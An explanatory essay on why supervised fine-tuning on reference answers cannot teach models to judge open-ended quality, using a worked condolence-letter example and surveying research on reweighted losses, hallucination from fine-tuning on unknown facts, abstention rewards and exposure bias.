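# Why supervised fine-tuning alone does not teach language models to judge open-ended quality, and what a learned reward adds

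## Fine-tuning on reference answers and the problem of open-ended quality

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The text is divided into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a model is also a probability distribution over every response it might give to a prompt. Researchers call the model viewed this way the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that means a rule for choosing actions.

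In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers take trillions of tokens of text from web pages, books and code, and adjust the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of the open model Tülu 3, gives an example in his online textbook, the RLHF Book. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained Llama model from Meta supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, then to John McCain, and then to a string of what look like calendar entries. Tülu 3, which has had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

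Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first part of that further training. Developers collect prompts and pair each one with a reference answer, or demonstration, that somebody has written or approved. They then continue training the model to predict the next token, using these pairs. The model learns to assign the reference answers higher probability, token by token, and developers hope it will give similar answers to prompts outside the collection.

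Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts but no reference answers. The model generates its own response, and a person, a program or a second model gives it a numerical score for quality, called the reward. Training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A learned reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on judgements of quality so that it can score any response.

Most developers run SFT first and reward-based training second. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this order in 2022, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) still follows it. Part of the reason is that a reward can only grade what the model produces, and a pretrained model that responds to a question with more questions produces little that is useful to grade.

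### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended when it has many acceptable answers of differing quality and no answer key or program that can check them. The question "What is 17 times 24?" is not open-ended, because it has one right answer, 408, which a calculator can check. A response of 407 is wrong however well it reads. A request for a letter of condolence, by contrast, has thousands of acceptable answers, some better than others. Most readers could rank a letter that mentions something particular about the dead man, a generic one, and one that gets his name wrong. But a good letter can't serve as an answer key, because another that shares hardly a word with it may be just as good.

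A question can have many correct answers and still be easy to grade. *Generation Space Size* (2025) pairs questions that have one correct answer with similar questions that have several, for instance asking for a country's official language and asking for any language spoken there. The second question allows more answers, but a list of languages still settles whether a response is right. Open-endedness is a matter of degree, and quality becomes hard to judge when no such list can cover the acceptable answers.

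Open-ended tasks make up much of what people ask for. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 real queries to GPT-4 by whether they allowed one valid response or several. After filtering, 26,070 were open-ended and 8,817 were not. The sample included only short, single-turn queries in English, so the ratio of about three to one may not hold for all traffic. Creative writing was the largest category among the open-ended queries, at 58%.

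Jiang and colleagues also asked groups of 25 people which of two responses to the same query was better, and members of the same group often disagreed. This makes it harder to treat quality as a single number. Nearly everyone will mark down a letter with the wrong name in it, but readers will differ on whether a plain letter is better than a lyrical one.

### Producing, judging and improving

Saying that a model is good at condolence letters can mean that it can write a good letter on request, tell a good letter from a bad one, or find what is wrong with its own draft and write a better one. The last ability requires more than judgement, since a critic may notice that a line sounds insincere without knowing how to fix it.

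In an early attempt to separate these jobs, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one model on each as a separate task. The model answered questions about a passage, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer had flaws, wrote criticisms, and rewrote answers using those criticisms. In one example, the model's first answer places a story about a king in a medieval kingdom. Its criticism points out that the story is set in the video game Minecraft, and its rewritten answer corrects the setting. Large models improved their own summaries in this way, but small ones did not. The written criticisms did not clearly catch up with the yes-or-no verdicts as models grew, which suggests that a model can detect a flaw in an answer without being able to describe it.

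The case for learned rewards relies on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Lambert observes in *Lecture 1*, the opening slides of a course on training from human feedback, that people can easily say which of two poems is better but can hardly ever write a masterpiece. It is plausible that judging is easier than writing for people and poems, but this is less certain for models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work suggesting that models are often no better at picking out the best of their own responses than at producing a good one.

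Experiments on revision show that a model can be capable of writing a much better answer and still not see what needs changing in the one it wrote. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 hard problems, including law essays and humanities prompts, and graded each response against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. A response passed only if it met every criterion. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its own answers over five turns without the checklist, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. When the researchers showed it the checklist after its first attempt, without telling it how to fix the answer, it reached 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model, stayed under 5% on its own and rose to 48.2% with the checklist. The comparison slightly overstates how poorly the models judge their own work, though, because the checklist also tells them what the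 examiner wants, which even a careful reviser might never guess.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked both people and models to answer questions and then revise their answers without hints. In one task, they read a film review, guessed the reviewer's score out of ten, and then reconsidered their guess. The average person's squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00 on the second look. All five main models got worse; the error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 1.59 to 2.06. Claude's first guesses were much better than the average person's, but it was worse at revising them. Tao and colleagues found that the cause varied by task and model. Sometimes the models failed to identify which answers needed work, and sometimes they identified them but failed to improve them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting that an error exists, locating it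 and correcting it as separate skills.

There is also contrary evidence that models that respond well tend to judge well. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by how well they judged other models' responses, with GPT-4o as the authority on both. The rankings closely matched, with a rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) of 0.97 on a set of hard technical instructions and 0.84 on a more open-ended set. To get figures that high, they first dropped more than half of the comparisons, those in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. Some of the discarded pairs were probably close calls between decent answers, which are common in open-ended work.

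In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks to see whether a model that answers a particular question correctly also correctly judges another model's answer to it. The link was weak once they controlled for whether the judged answer was right. The models were also too lenient as judges, passing 1 to 7 percentage points more answers than they should have on school arithmetic problems and 23 to 36 points more on a set of writing tasks.

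These two results can both be true. General competence improves both writing and judging, but a model that can write a good letter may still miss the faults in a bad one it has just written.

What a model learns from fine-tuning depends on which ability the training data demonstrate. A set of good condolence letters shows how to write them, but it contains no bad letters and no assessments of quality. SFT can train a model to judge quality when the examples are themselves judgements, which is how Saunders and colleagues trained theirs, but ordinary demonstrations are not judgements.

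### Why not simply train on good answers?

Still, if people can write good letters, a developer might reasonably fine-tune a model on many of them and skip scoring altogether. The model would then write good letters, and it would hardly matter whether it could also grade them.

Specialists took this possibility seriously. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT had made reinforcement learning from human feedback famous, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay he posted online, wrote that the need for it had puzzled him for a while. RL looked like the worse bargain. A score arrives only at the end of a response and does not show which parts earned it, and human scores are slow and expensive to gather. (He used "RL" broadly, for any method that relies on an external scoring function.)

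The most intuitive justification Goldberg considered is that language offers many ways to say the same thing, while SFT pushes the model towards one prescribed wording and penalises even small departures. He doubted that this mattered much, since supervised training works very well in practice, and wrote of the argument, "I am still not convinced." He gave more weight to a point from learning theory. Demonstrations give only positive feedback, so a careless teacher who leaves out important examples can lead a learner to the wrong rule. A learner who can try out an answer and be told it is wrong can correct that mistake. He was finally persuaded by an argument about factual questions, where a reference answer may contain things the model does not know.

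Some readers of the essay questioned this. One pointed out in a comment that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the model trained with SFT alone made things up less often than the versions trained with RL. Another asked whether a supervised loss on preferences could do the same job without RL. That question separates the information about which answers are better from the algorithm that uses it, two things the debate often merged.

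*LIMA* raised a stronger doubt the same year. It argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects the format in which to present it. If so, a small set of well-chosen demonstrations should accomplish much of that later training. The RLHF Book grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but replies that these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. It also contrasts SFT, which adjusts the prediction of each next token, with training on preferences, which compares whole responses and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to copy.

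### One prompt, four responses

A small example shows how the two kinds of training work, step by step. Suppose a user writes: "My colleague Ruth's father died on Sunday. I never met him, but she often talked about his garden. Write two sentences for a card." Suppose also that the model can give only four responses, although a real model spreads its probability over a vast number. The figures here are invented.

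| Response | Text | Description | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I was so sorry to hear about your father. We never met, but I feel I know his garden from the way you talked about it." | The reference answer | 0.30 |
| B | "Ruth, I am very sad for you at the news of your dad's death. You made me see that garden of his so clearly that I wish I had known him." | An equally good paraphrase | 0.30 |
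| C | "Please accept my condolences on the loss of your father. My thoughts are with you and your family." | Dull but acceptable | 0.25 |
| D | "I was heartbroken to hear about your father. I will always remember the afternoon he walked me round his roses and sent me home with an armful." | A fluent fabrication | 0.15 |

Most people would rate A and B equally good and C clearly worse. D is the most vivid but easily the worst, because the afternoon it describes never happened and Ruth may well know that. The probabilities come from the model before any fine-tuning on this prompt, and they measure how likely each response is, not how good it is. The fine-tuning data for this prompt contain only A.

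## What the imitation loss rewards and punishes

To fine-tune on response A, the training software feeds the model the prompt followed by the text of A. At each position it reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next in A. The loss, the number that training tries to make smaller, adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

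Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token t of the reference answer, and p is the model's probability for that token given the prompt and the earlier reference tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total is the negative logarithm of the probability of A as a whole and depends on nothing else about the response. In the example, it is −log 0.30, or about 1.20.

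### One update

Language models compute a raw score, called a logit, for each option. A formula called softmax then converts the logits to probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The log-probability of A is therefore A's logit minus the logarithm of that total. Differentiating this expression shows how far, and in which direction, one training step pushes each logit:

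push = (1 for the reference, 0 for anything else) − current probability

| Response | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the reference | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.53 |
| B, the equally good paraphrase | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| C, dull but acceptable | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| D, the fabrication | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 |

The last column adds each push to its logit in full, a far bigger step than real training takes. The update pushes the good paraphrase (B) down twice as hard as the fabrication (D), because the push depends only on probability and B was twice as likely. B loses 36% of its probability and D loses 25%, so the model is now only 1.7 times as likely to write B as D.

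Real training applies the rule to each token in turn, which in this case penalizes the fabrication, D, even less. If each word is a token, the first word of the reference raises the logit of "I" by 0.55 and lowers that of "Ruth" by 0.30. This helps D as well as A, because both begin "I was", and hurts B, which begins "Ruth". D is penalized only at the third word, where A has "so" and D has "heartbroken". After a full step at every word, D's probability has fallen from 0.15 to 0.13, and B's from 0.30 to 0.19.

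The example understates SFT's effect in one respect, because it gives every option its own logit. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on A may well make B more likely if the network represents the two letters as similar. SFT would be of little use without this kind of generalisation, but the loss does not reward it. If B becomes more likely, that is because of what the network learned in pretraining, and the loss on this example is still lowest when B has zero probability.

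### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the main complaints against this objective in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The OpenAI team wanted summaries of Reddit posts that people would judge to be good. They argued that maximising the likelihood of human-written summaries is a different goal, partly because it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

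Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between "sorry" and "sad" where A has "sorry". The loss at that word is 0.69. The loss is also 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly between "garden" and "yacht" where A has "garden", although writing "sad" would be harmless and writing "yacht" would baffle Ruth.

They also objected that the objective rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. In one post from their data, a 20-year-old man who had had a girlfriend for three years without going on a date said he was nervous and excited about his first one. The reference summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and calls him terrified. This could easily mislead a reader, but SFT cannot penalize it. Such summaries were not rare, as the labellers gave full marks for overall quality to only 23% of the references.

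The loss does treat tokens differently in one way. The push on a reference token is 1 minus its probability, so it is strongest for the least probable tokens. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to sort the tokens of reference answers into core tokens, which carry the reasoning, and trivial tokens, which could be replaced with other wording. They then measured the probability a small Qwen model gave each token. Core tokens mostly had high probabilities, while most low-probability tokens were trivial, which suggests that SFT pushes hardest on wording that could be replaced.

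That may not carry over to condolence letters. The least predictable word in A could be "garden", if the model tends to use stock phrases, and that word makes the letter worth sending. A surprising token can be what the model most needs to learn, or it can be noise. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell the cases apart by how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. If the spread is wide, the model is unsure and the reference may be informative. If the model has settled on one word and the reference has another, the paper calls the token a confident conflict, as when the reference has "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Ordinary SFT pushes equally hard in both cases. Leaving out of the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% on both probability and spread avoided most of the damage that SFT had done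 to the model's general abilities.

### Learning without bad examples

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the SFT update with the simplest reinforcement learning update. Both use the gradient of a response's log-probability, but RL weights each response by its reward, while SFT trains only on approved responses and so provides no supervision on mediocre or bad ones.

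D's probability falls in the table only because the probability of everything other than A falls, and nothing in the data separates D from B. The data also doesn't show what makes A good. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, points out that a target answer can demonstrate tone, facts and level of detail without showing which of its parts distinguish it from another acceptable answer.

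Because of this gap, a careless or hostile teacher can leave the learner with the wrong rule, as Goldberg warned. Suppose every letter in the training set contains a vivid, true detail about the dead person. Two rules fit the data: "include a vivid detail" and "include a vivid detail that the sender really knows". D fits only the first. More letters of the same kind will never show which rule is right, but a single "no" to D would rule out the first. However, Goldberg's argument assumes that the teacher always answers truthfully, and a hurried rater might well approve of D.

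The argument also applies less strongly to ordinary data than to a hostile teacher. SFT estimates how often people write things, so what they don't write is also evidence. If thousands of senders who never met the deceased write letters and none of them claims to remember him, the loss pushes the probability of such claims towards zero, because any probability given to them is taken away from what people did write.

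### What changes with many writers

The same reasoning answers much of the complaint about paraphrases. Suppose 100 people respond to the prompt about Ruth's father, and 45 write A, 45 write B, 10 write C and nobody writes D. Averaged over the 100 references, the push on each logit is the share of writers who chose that response minus the model's current probability. That is +0.15 for A and B, and −0.15 for C and D. Training now raises the paraphrase's logit as fast as A's and lowers the fabrication's.

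The pushes stop when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lists the property among the classical justifications for the log loss. It is a good reason to share Goldberg's doubts about the paraphrase argument, because in expectation SFT doesn't punish paraphrases that the writers themselves use.

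Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how far this holds in practice. They measured diversity by the collision rate, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match or, for longer texts, their average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that the collision rates of the model and the writers differ by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its average loss minus the lowest average loss any model could achieve.

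They then fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave answers that were too uniform, which collided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents' answers. After about 3,000 examples, the typical collision rate of every model on every survey was within 10% of the human figure. Fine-tuning on programs written by people also moved models towards the human level, whether they had started out too varied or too uniform.

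Small datasets could make a model's answers more uniform. The one model that had started near the human level on the surveys became much too uniform early in fine-tuning, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered. Opinion surveys are also an easy test, because each question has a short list of possible answers. For longer texts, the bound soon becomes uninformative. If the excess loss is 0.02 per token, a 50-token letter has a total excess of 1, and the bound then only guarantees that the collision rates differ by at most 1, which is true of any two models.

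Open-ended fine-tuning data also tend to have one reference per prompt, so the model has to average across different prompts that resemble each other. Adding a few references may not help much. When Liu and colleagues trained on three answers per question instead of one, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT consistently reduces diversity, and initially attributes this partly to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Lower diversity can be an improvement if the model previously varied more than human writers do, but neglecting what some of those writers do is a fault. Under the averaging argument, we would expect such neglect only when data are scarce or training is imperfect.

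Even unlimited data would not resolve the second complaint of Stiennon and colleagues. In the example with 100 writers, SFT pushed D down because the writers avoided it. If 20 of them had embellished their letters the way D does, the push on D would have been +0.05. The model learns what its writers tend to do, which is a guide to quality only to the extent that the writers are good.

### SFT as reinforcement learning with a strange reward

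In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the SFT update as a reinforcement learning update and identified the reward it implies. They wanted to find out why models trained with SFT often generalise less well than models trained with RL.

The standard method in RL, the policy gradient, draws a response y from the model and moves the parameters in the direction r(y) ∇log p(y), where r(y) is the reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. On average the update is

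Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y),

summed over all possible responses. The SFT update is just ∇log p(A), since A is the reference. To give it the same form, write it as a sum over all responses in which only A counts, then multiply and divide each term by p(y):

∇log p(A) = Σ p(y) × [1(y = A) / p(y)] × ∇log p(y)

The term 1(y = A) equals 1 if the response is exactly A and 0 otherwise. The expression in square brackets takes the place of the reward. SFT is therefore equivalent, on average, to a policy gradient that gives the reference a reward of one divided by its probability and every other response a reward of zero.

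In the example, A receives a reward of 1/0.30 = 3.33, and B, C and D receive 0. The average reward is therefore 0.30 × 3.33 = 1. The policy gradient changes each response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives 0.30 × (3.33 − 1) = +0.70 for A and 0.30 × (0 − 1) = −0.30 for B, and the same formula gives the table's figures for C and D. The paraphrase and the fabrication both receive zero reward, and B's logit falls faster only because the model is more likely to produce B.

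SFT pushes harder on unlikely references than on likely ones, but its push on A's logit can never exceed 1. Wu and colleagues saw the division by probability as the main problem. If the model gave A a probability of 0.01, the implied reward would be 100, and they argued that such weights make training unstable and lead the model to overfit unlikely references. But the model would draw A only once in 100 tries, so the two factors cancel. SFT also doesn't draw samples, so it avoids the large swings that such a reward would cause in actual RL.

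### What reweighting repairs

Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), is a one-line code change that multiplies the loss on each reference token by the model's current probability for that token. This cancels the division and gives every reference token a reward of 1. Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked maths problems and tested them on five sets of maths questions. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. But on factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives less weight to tokens with low probability, which include those stating facts the model hasn't learned.

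Li and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range of tasks, using a loss essentially equivalent to DFT's. This loss beat the log loss on mathematics, where the models gave reference tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before training. On medical questions, where that average was around 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles that were probably new to the models, one model reached 35% correct with the log loss but stayed at zero with the other.

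In a test closer to open-ended work, they also fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 general instructions and had a model judge compare the responses. After adjusting for response length, the judge preferred the DFT-style model 41.0% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to the greater knowledge of larger models. But they also trained the smallest model with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 25 times that of the middle one, so model size may not fully explain the trend.

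Other groups have had mixed results, even in maths. Diao and colleagues found that DFT did worse than SFT on maths for all three models they tested, by 3.7 to 11.2 points. Averaging over science, maths and instruction-following tests, Liu and colleagues found that DFT did much better than SFT on Qwen3 models but worse on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. DFT seems to help when the model's own expectations are a good guide to which parts of a reference to trust.

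DFT has another drawback on open-ended tasks, because it doesn't preserve the proportions in which writers use different paraphrases, as the log loss does. Multiplying the gradient of log p by p gives the gradient of p, so DFT in effect maximises the chance that the model reproduces the reference. Suppose 60% of writers choose A and 40% choose B. The log loss is lowest when the model writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, whereas DFT's objective is highest when the model always writes A, since that matches the most references. *InfoSFT* (2026) warns that where several responses are valid, pushing every observed response towards a probability of 1 risks fitting individual samples instead of the population of experts. *PriFT* (2026) found signs of this narrowing in practice. Under DFT, whose weights depend on the model's changing predictions, tokens that were already likely moved closer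 to certainty than they did under SFT.

DFT also does not fix the original fault in the condolence example. Applied to whole responses, it multiplies each push by 0.30, giving +0.21 for A, −0.09 for B, −0.075 for C and −0.045 for D. It still pushes the paraphrase (B) down twice as hard as the fabrication (D). In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a weight of zero or more on a reference token can enlarge, shrink or cancel its direct push on the logits, but can never reverse it. The proof does not cover indirect effects through the network's shared parameters. Still, the model cannot learn from any weight on A that B is good and D is bad. Training would need scores for B and D to teach this, and the fine-tuning data contain neither.

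## What imitation teaches when the model differs from the writer

Response A, the reference letter for Ruth, uses only what the prompt supplies. Suppose a closer colleague had written the reference instead and mentioned the dahlias her father grew, which might well have made it a better letter. The prompt mentions only a garden, so the model cannot infer the dahlias from it, but SFT would still train the model to name them. The model may memorise that this prompt goes with dahlias, which does little harm. Or it may learn to supply a touching detail whether or not the prompt provides one, and that habit produces letters like D.

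### Facts the model does not know

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made this argument about factual questions in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg spelled it out in his essay. If the model already knows the answer to a training question, fine-tuning teaches it to draw on what it learned in pretraining. If it doesn't, fine-tuning still trains it to answer confidently, and a model that generalises from this will make up plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers can't easily leave out the questions the model doesn't know the answers to, because they don't know which ones those are.

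Under RL, the model generates its own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to answer from its own knowledge or to abstain. Goldberg thought this argument showed that RL was necessary for questions that call on the model's own knowledge. He excluded tasks such as summarization, where everything can come from the supplied text. He also applied the argument to the models that developers were then training on ChatGPT's answers. Such a model's knowledge differs from ChatGPT's, so it may learn to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer and to decline questions that it could have answered itself.

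In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model learns new facts in fine-tuning. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S short factual questions, such as where a town is. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

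The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point for a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and leaving them out would have made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all and did worse on the test questions. Test accuracy, in per cent, roughly followed a straight line:

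accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on the questions that the original model had answered most reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between those two points.

The damage may have a cause other than the one Schulman proposed, even though this evidence appears to support him strongly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen model the country of each of up to a million fictional places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million name-like places, its accuracy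 on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak, but with codes it never fell by more than 4. If learning unknown answers taught a general habit of guessing, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the main cause is interference, in which new facts about Bergadena disturb stored facts about similar places, such as Milan.

In a separate experiment with real facts, ordinary SFT lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by about 15 points. Adding a penalty for departing from the model's earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points without using a reward, and the model still learned the new facts.

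The experiment with codes doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, though. A model might learn to guess only when a name looks like a serial number, which wouldn't change its answers about Milan. Both studies also measured the loss of facts the models had known, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions they could never answer.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested those questions more directly by fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia. One copy, trained on the correct answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar, which Schulman and Goldberg would expect. Another copy was trained to answer "I don't know" to questions the original model had done badly on, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned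 the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

So SFT can teach a model to abstain, and Goldberg was wrong that only RL can do it. But the developers must first grade the model's own answers to find out what it doesn't know. Those grades supply some of the information that a reward would, so the method is no longer plain imitation of a writer.

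### When a guess pays

Whether RL discourages a model from making up answers depends on the reward for "I don't know". Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. When abstaining also earned −3, answering was never worse than abstaining, and the model learned to guess. When abstaining earned 0, answering scored higher on average only if p was above 0.6, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

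In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the hallucinations that survive later training to the same incentive. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure, so developers who want high scores will favour the one that guesses. They propose that test instructions include a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

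Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors arise before fine-tuning begins. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. So fine-tuning on unknown answers can't be the whole explanation, even if it makes the problem worse.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the options on four sets of factual questions. The table gives their average results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. For the version with "I don't know" labels, they gave that label to every training question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. The two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-valued reward changed the score for abstaining to 0.

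| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL with the two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| RL with the three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Ordinary SFT did badly, but RL with the wrong reward also eliminated abstention and left the model wrong more often than before. The three-valued reward improved on relabelled SFT by keeping more of the correct answers. On Qwen2.5 7B, relabelled SFT gave slightly fewer wrong answers (11.3% against 12.9%) but only about half as many correct ones (9.8% against 18.6%). This may be because the labels stay fixed, while a reward grades the model's answers as they change during training.

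Goldberg worried that either method might teach a model to say "I don't know" too often. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen with a fixed three-valued reward. Early in training, the model may abstain so often that all its sampled responses to a question are abstentions. These all receive the same score, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from and the model keeps abstaining.

These experiments mostly used questions with known answers. In longer writing, rewarding general quality can make a model less truthful. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that RL with a reward for factual accuracy turned 20% to 50% of previously wrong short answers into "I do not know" and preserved most of the correct ones. But a general reward from a model judge increased hallucination in long responses. Reward models can also lack the knowledge to judge accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained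 one on data in which every unfamiliar example was a correct response, and it then rated unfamiliar falsehoods as correct too. Such a reward model could easily give letter D a high score.

### Continuing from its own text

In fine-tuning, the model always continues from the reference's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. If the model has begun a letter to Ruth with "I will always remember the afternoon he", the references may not show how to continue, because no honest writer in the user's position would have begun that way. One slip may therefore take the model into unfamiliar text and make another slip more likely.

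The classic analysis comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to drive a car, say, from recordings of an expert. Training it to predict the expert's next action is called behaviour cloning, and SFT is the same method applied to text. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path, and the task has H steps. In the worst case, a mistake ruins every step from then on. A mistake at the first step costs H steps, one at the second costs H − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most about

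ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2.

Doubling the length of a task quadruples the loss. If ε is 0.001, a task of 100 steps may lose about 5 of them, and a task of 200 steps may lose about 20.

An algorithm called DAgger avoids this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches. If ε is now the error rate in those situations, and each mistake loses at most μ steps because the expert knows how to recover from it, the loss is at most μεH, which grows only in proportion to length. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, μ can be as large as H and the advantage disappears.

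This comparison favours training a model on its own text less than it seems to. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound overstates the error of behaviour cloning with the log loss, which SFT uses. The older analysis counts wrong steps one by one, whereas minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole responses.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the result in a form that suits text. Suppose training selects one of N possible policies, the writer's own policy is among them, and there are n demonstrations. Then, except with a small probability δ,

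(distance between the model's and the writer's distributions)² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n.

The distance here is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each letter gets a single grade between 0 and 1, the model's average grade falls short of the writer's by at most this distance. The bound has no term for the letter's length.

Foster and colleagues find that the loss grows linearly with the length of the task, as it does with DAgger, when every step earns its own reward and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. When the expert's choices vary, as human writers' do, the loss can still grow quadratically in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments, copying an expert at a walking simulation or an Atari game did not become harder as the task grew longer. Copying a model that closed nested brackets did become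 harder, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex expert.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the model cannot represent the writer, next-token training can magnify the mismatch in proportion to the length of the response, even if another available policy would imitate the writer much better. They give the example of training a weak model on the output of a powerful one. Asking the writer about the model's own text does not remove this barrier, which applies to any method that adds up a separate loss for each token. Developers should therefore worry most about exposure bias when the model lacks the capacity to imitate the writer.

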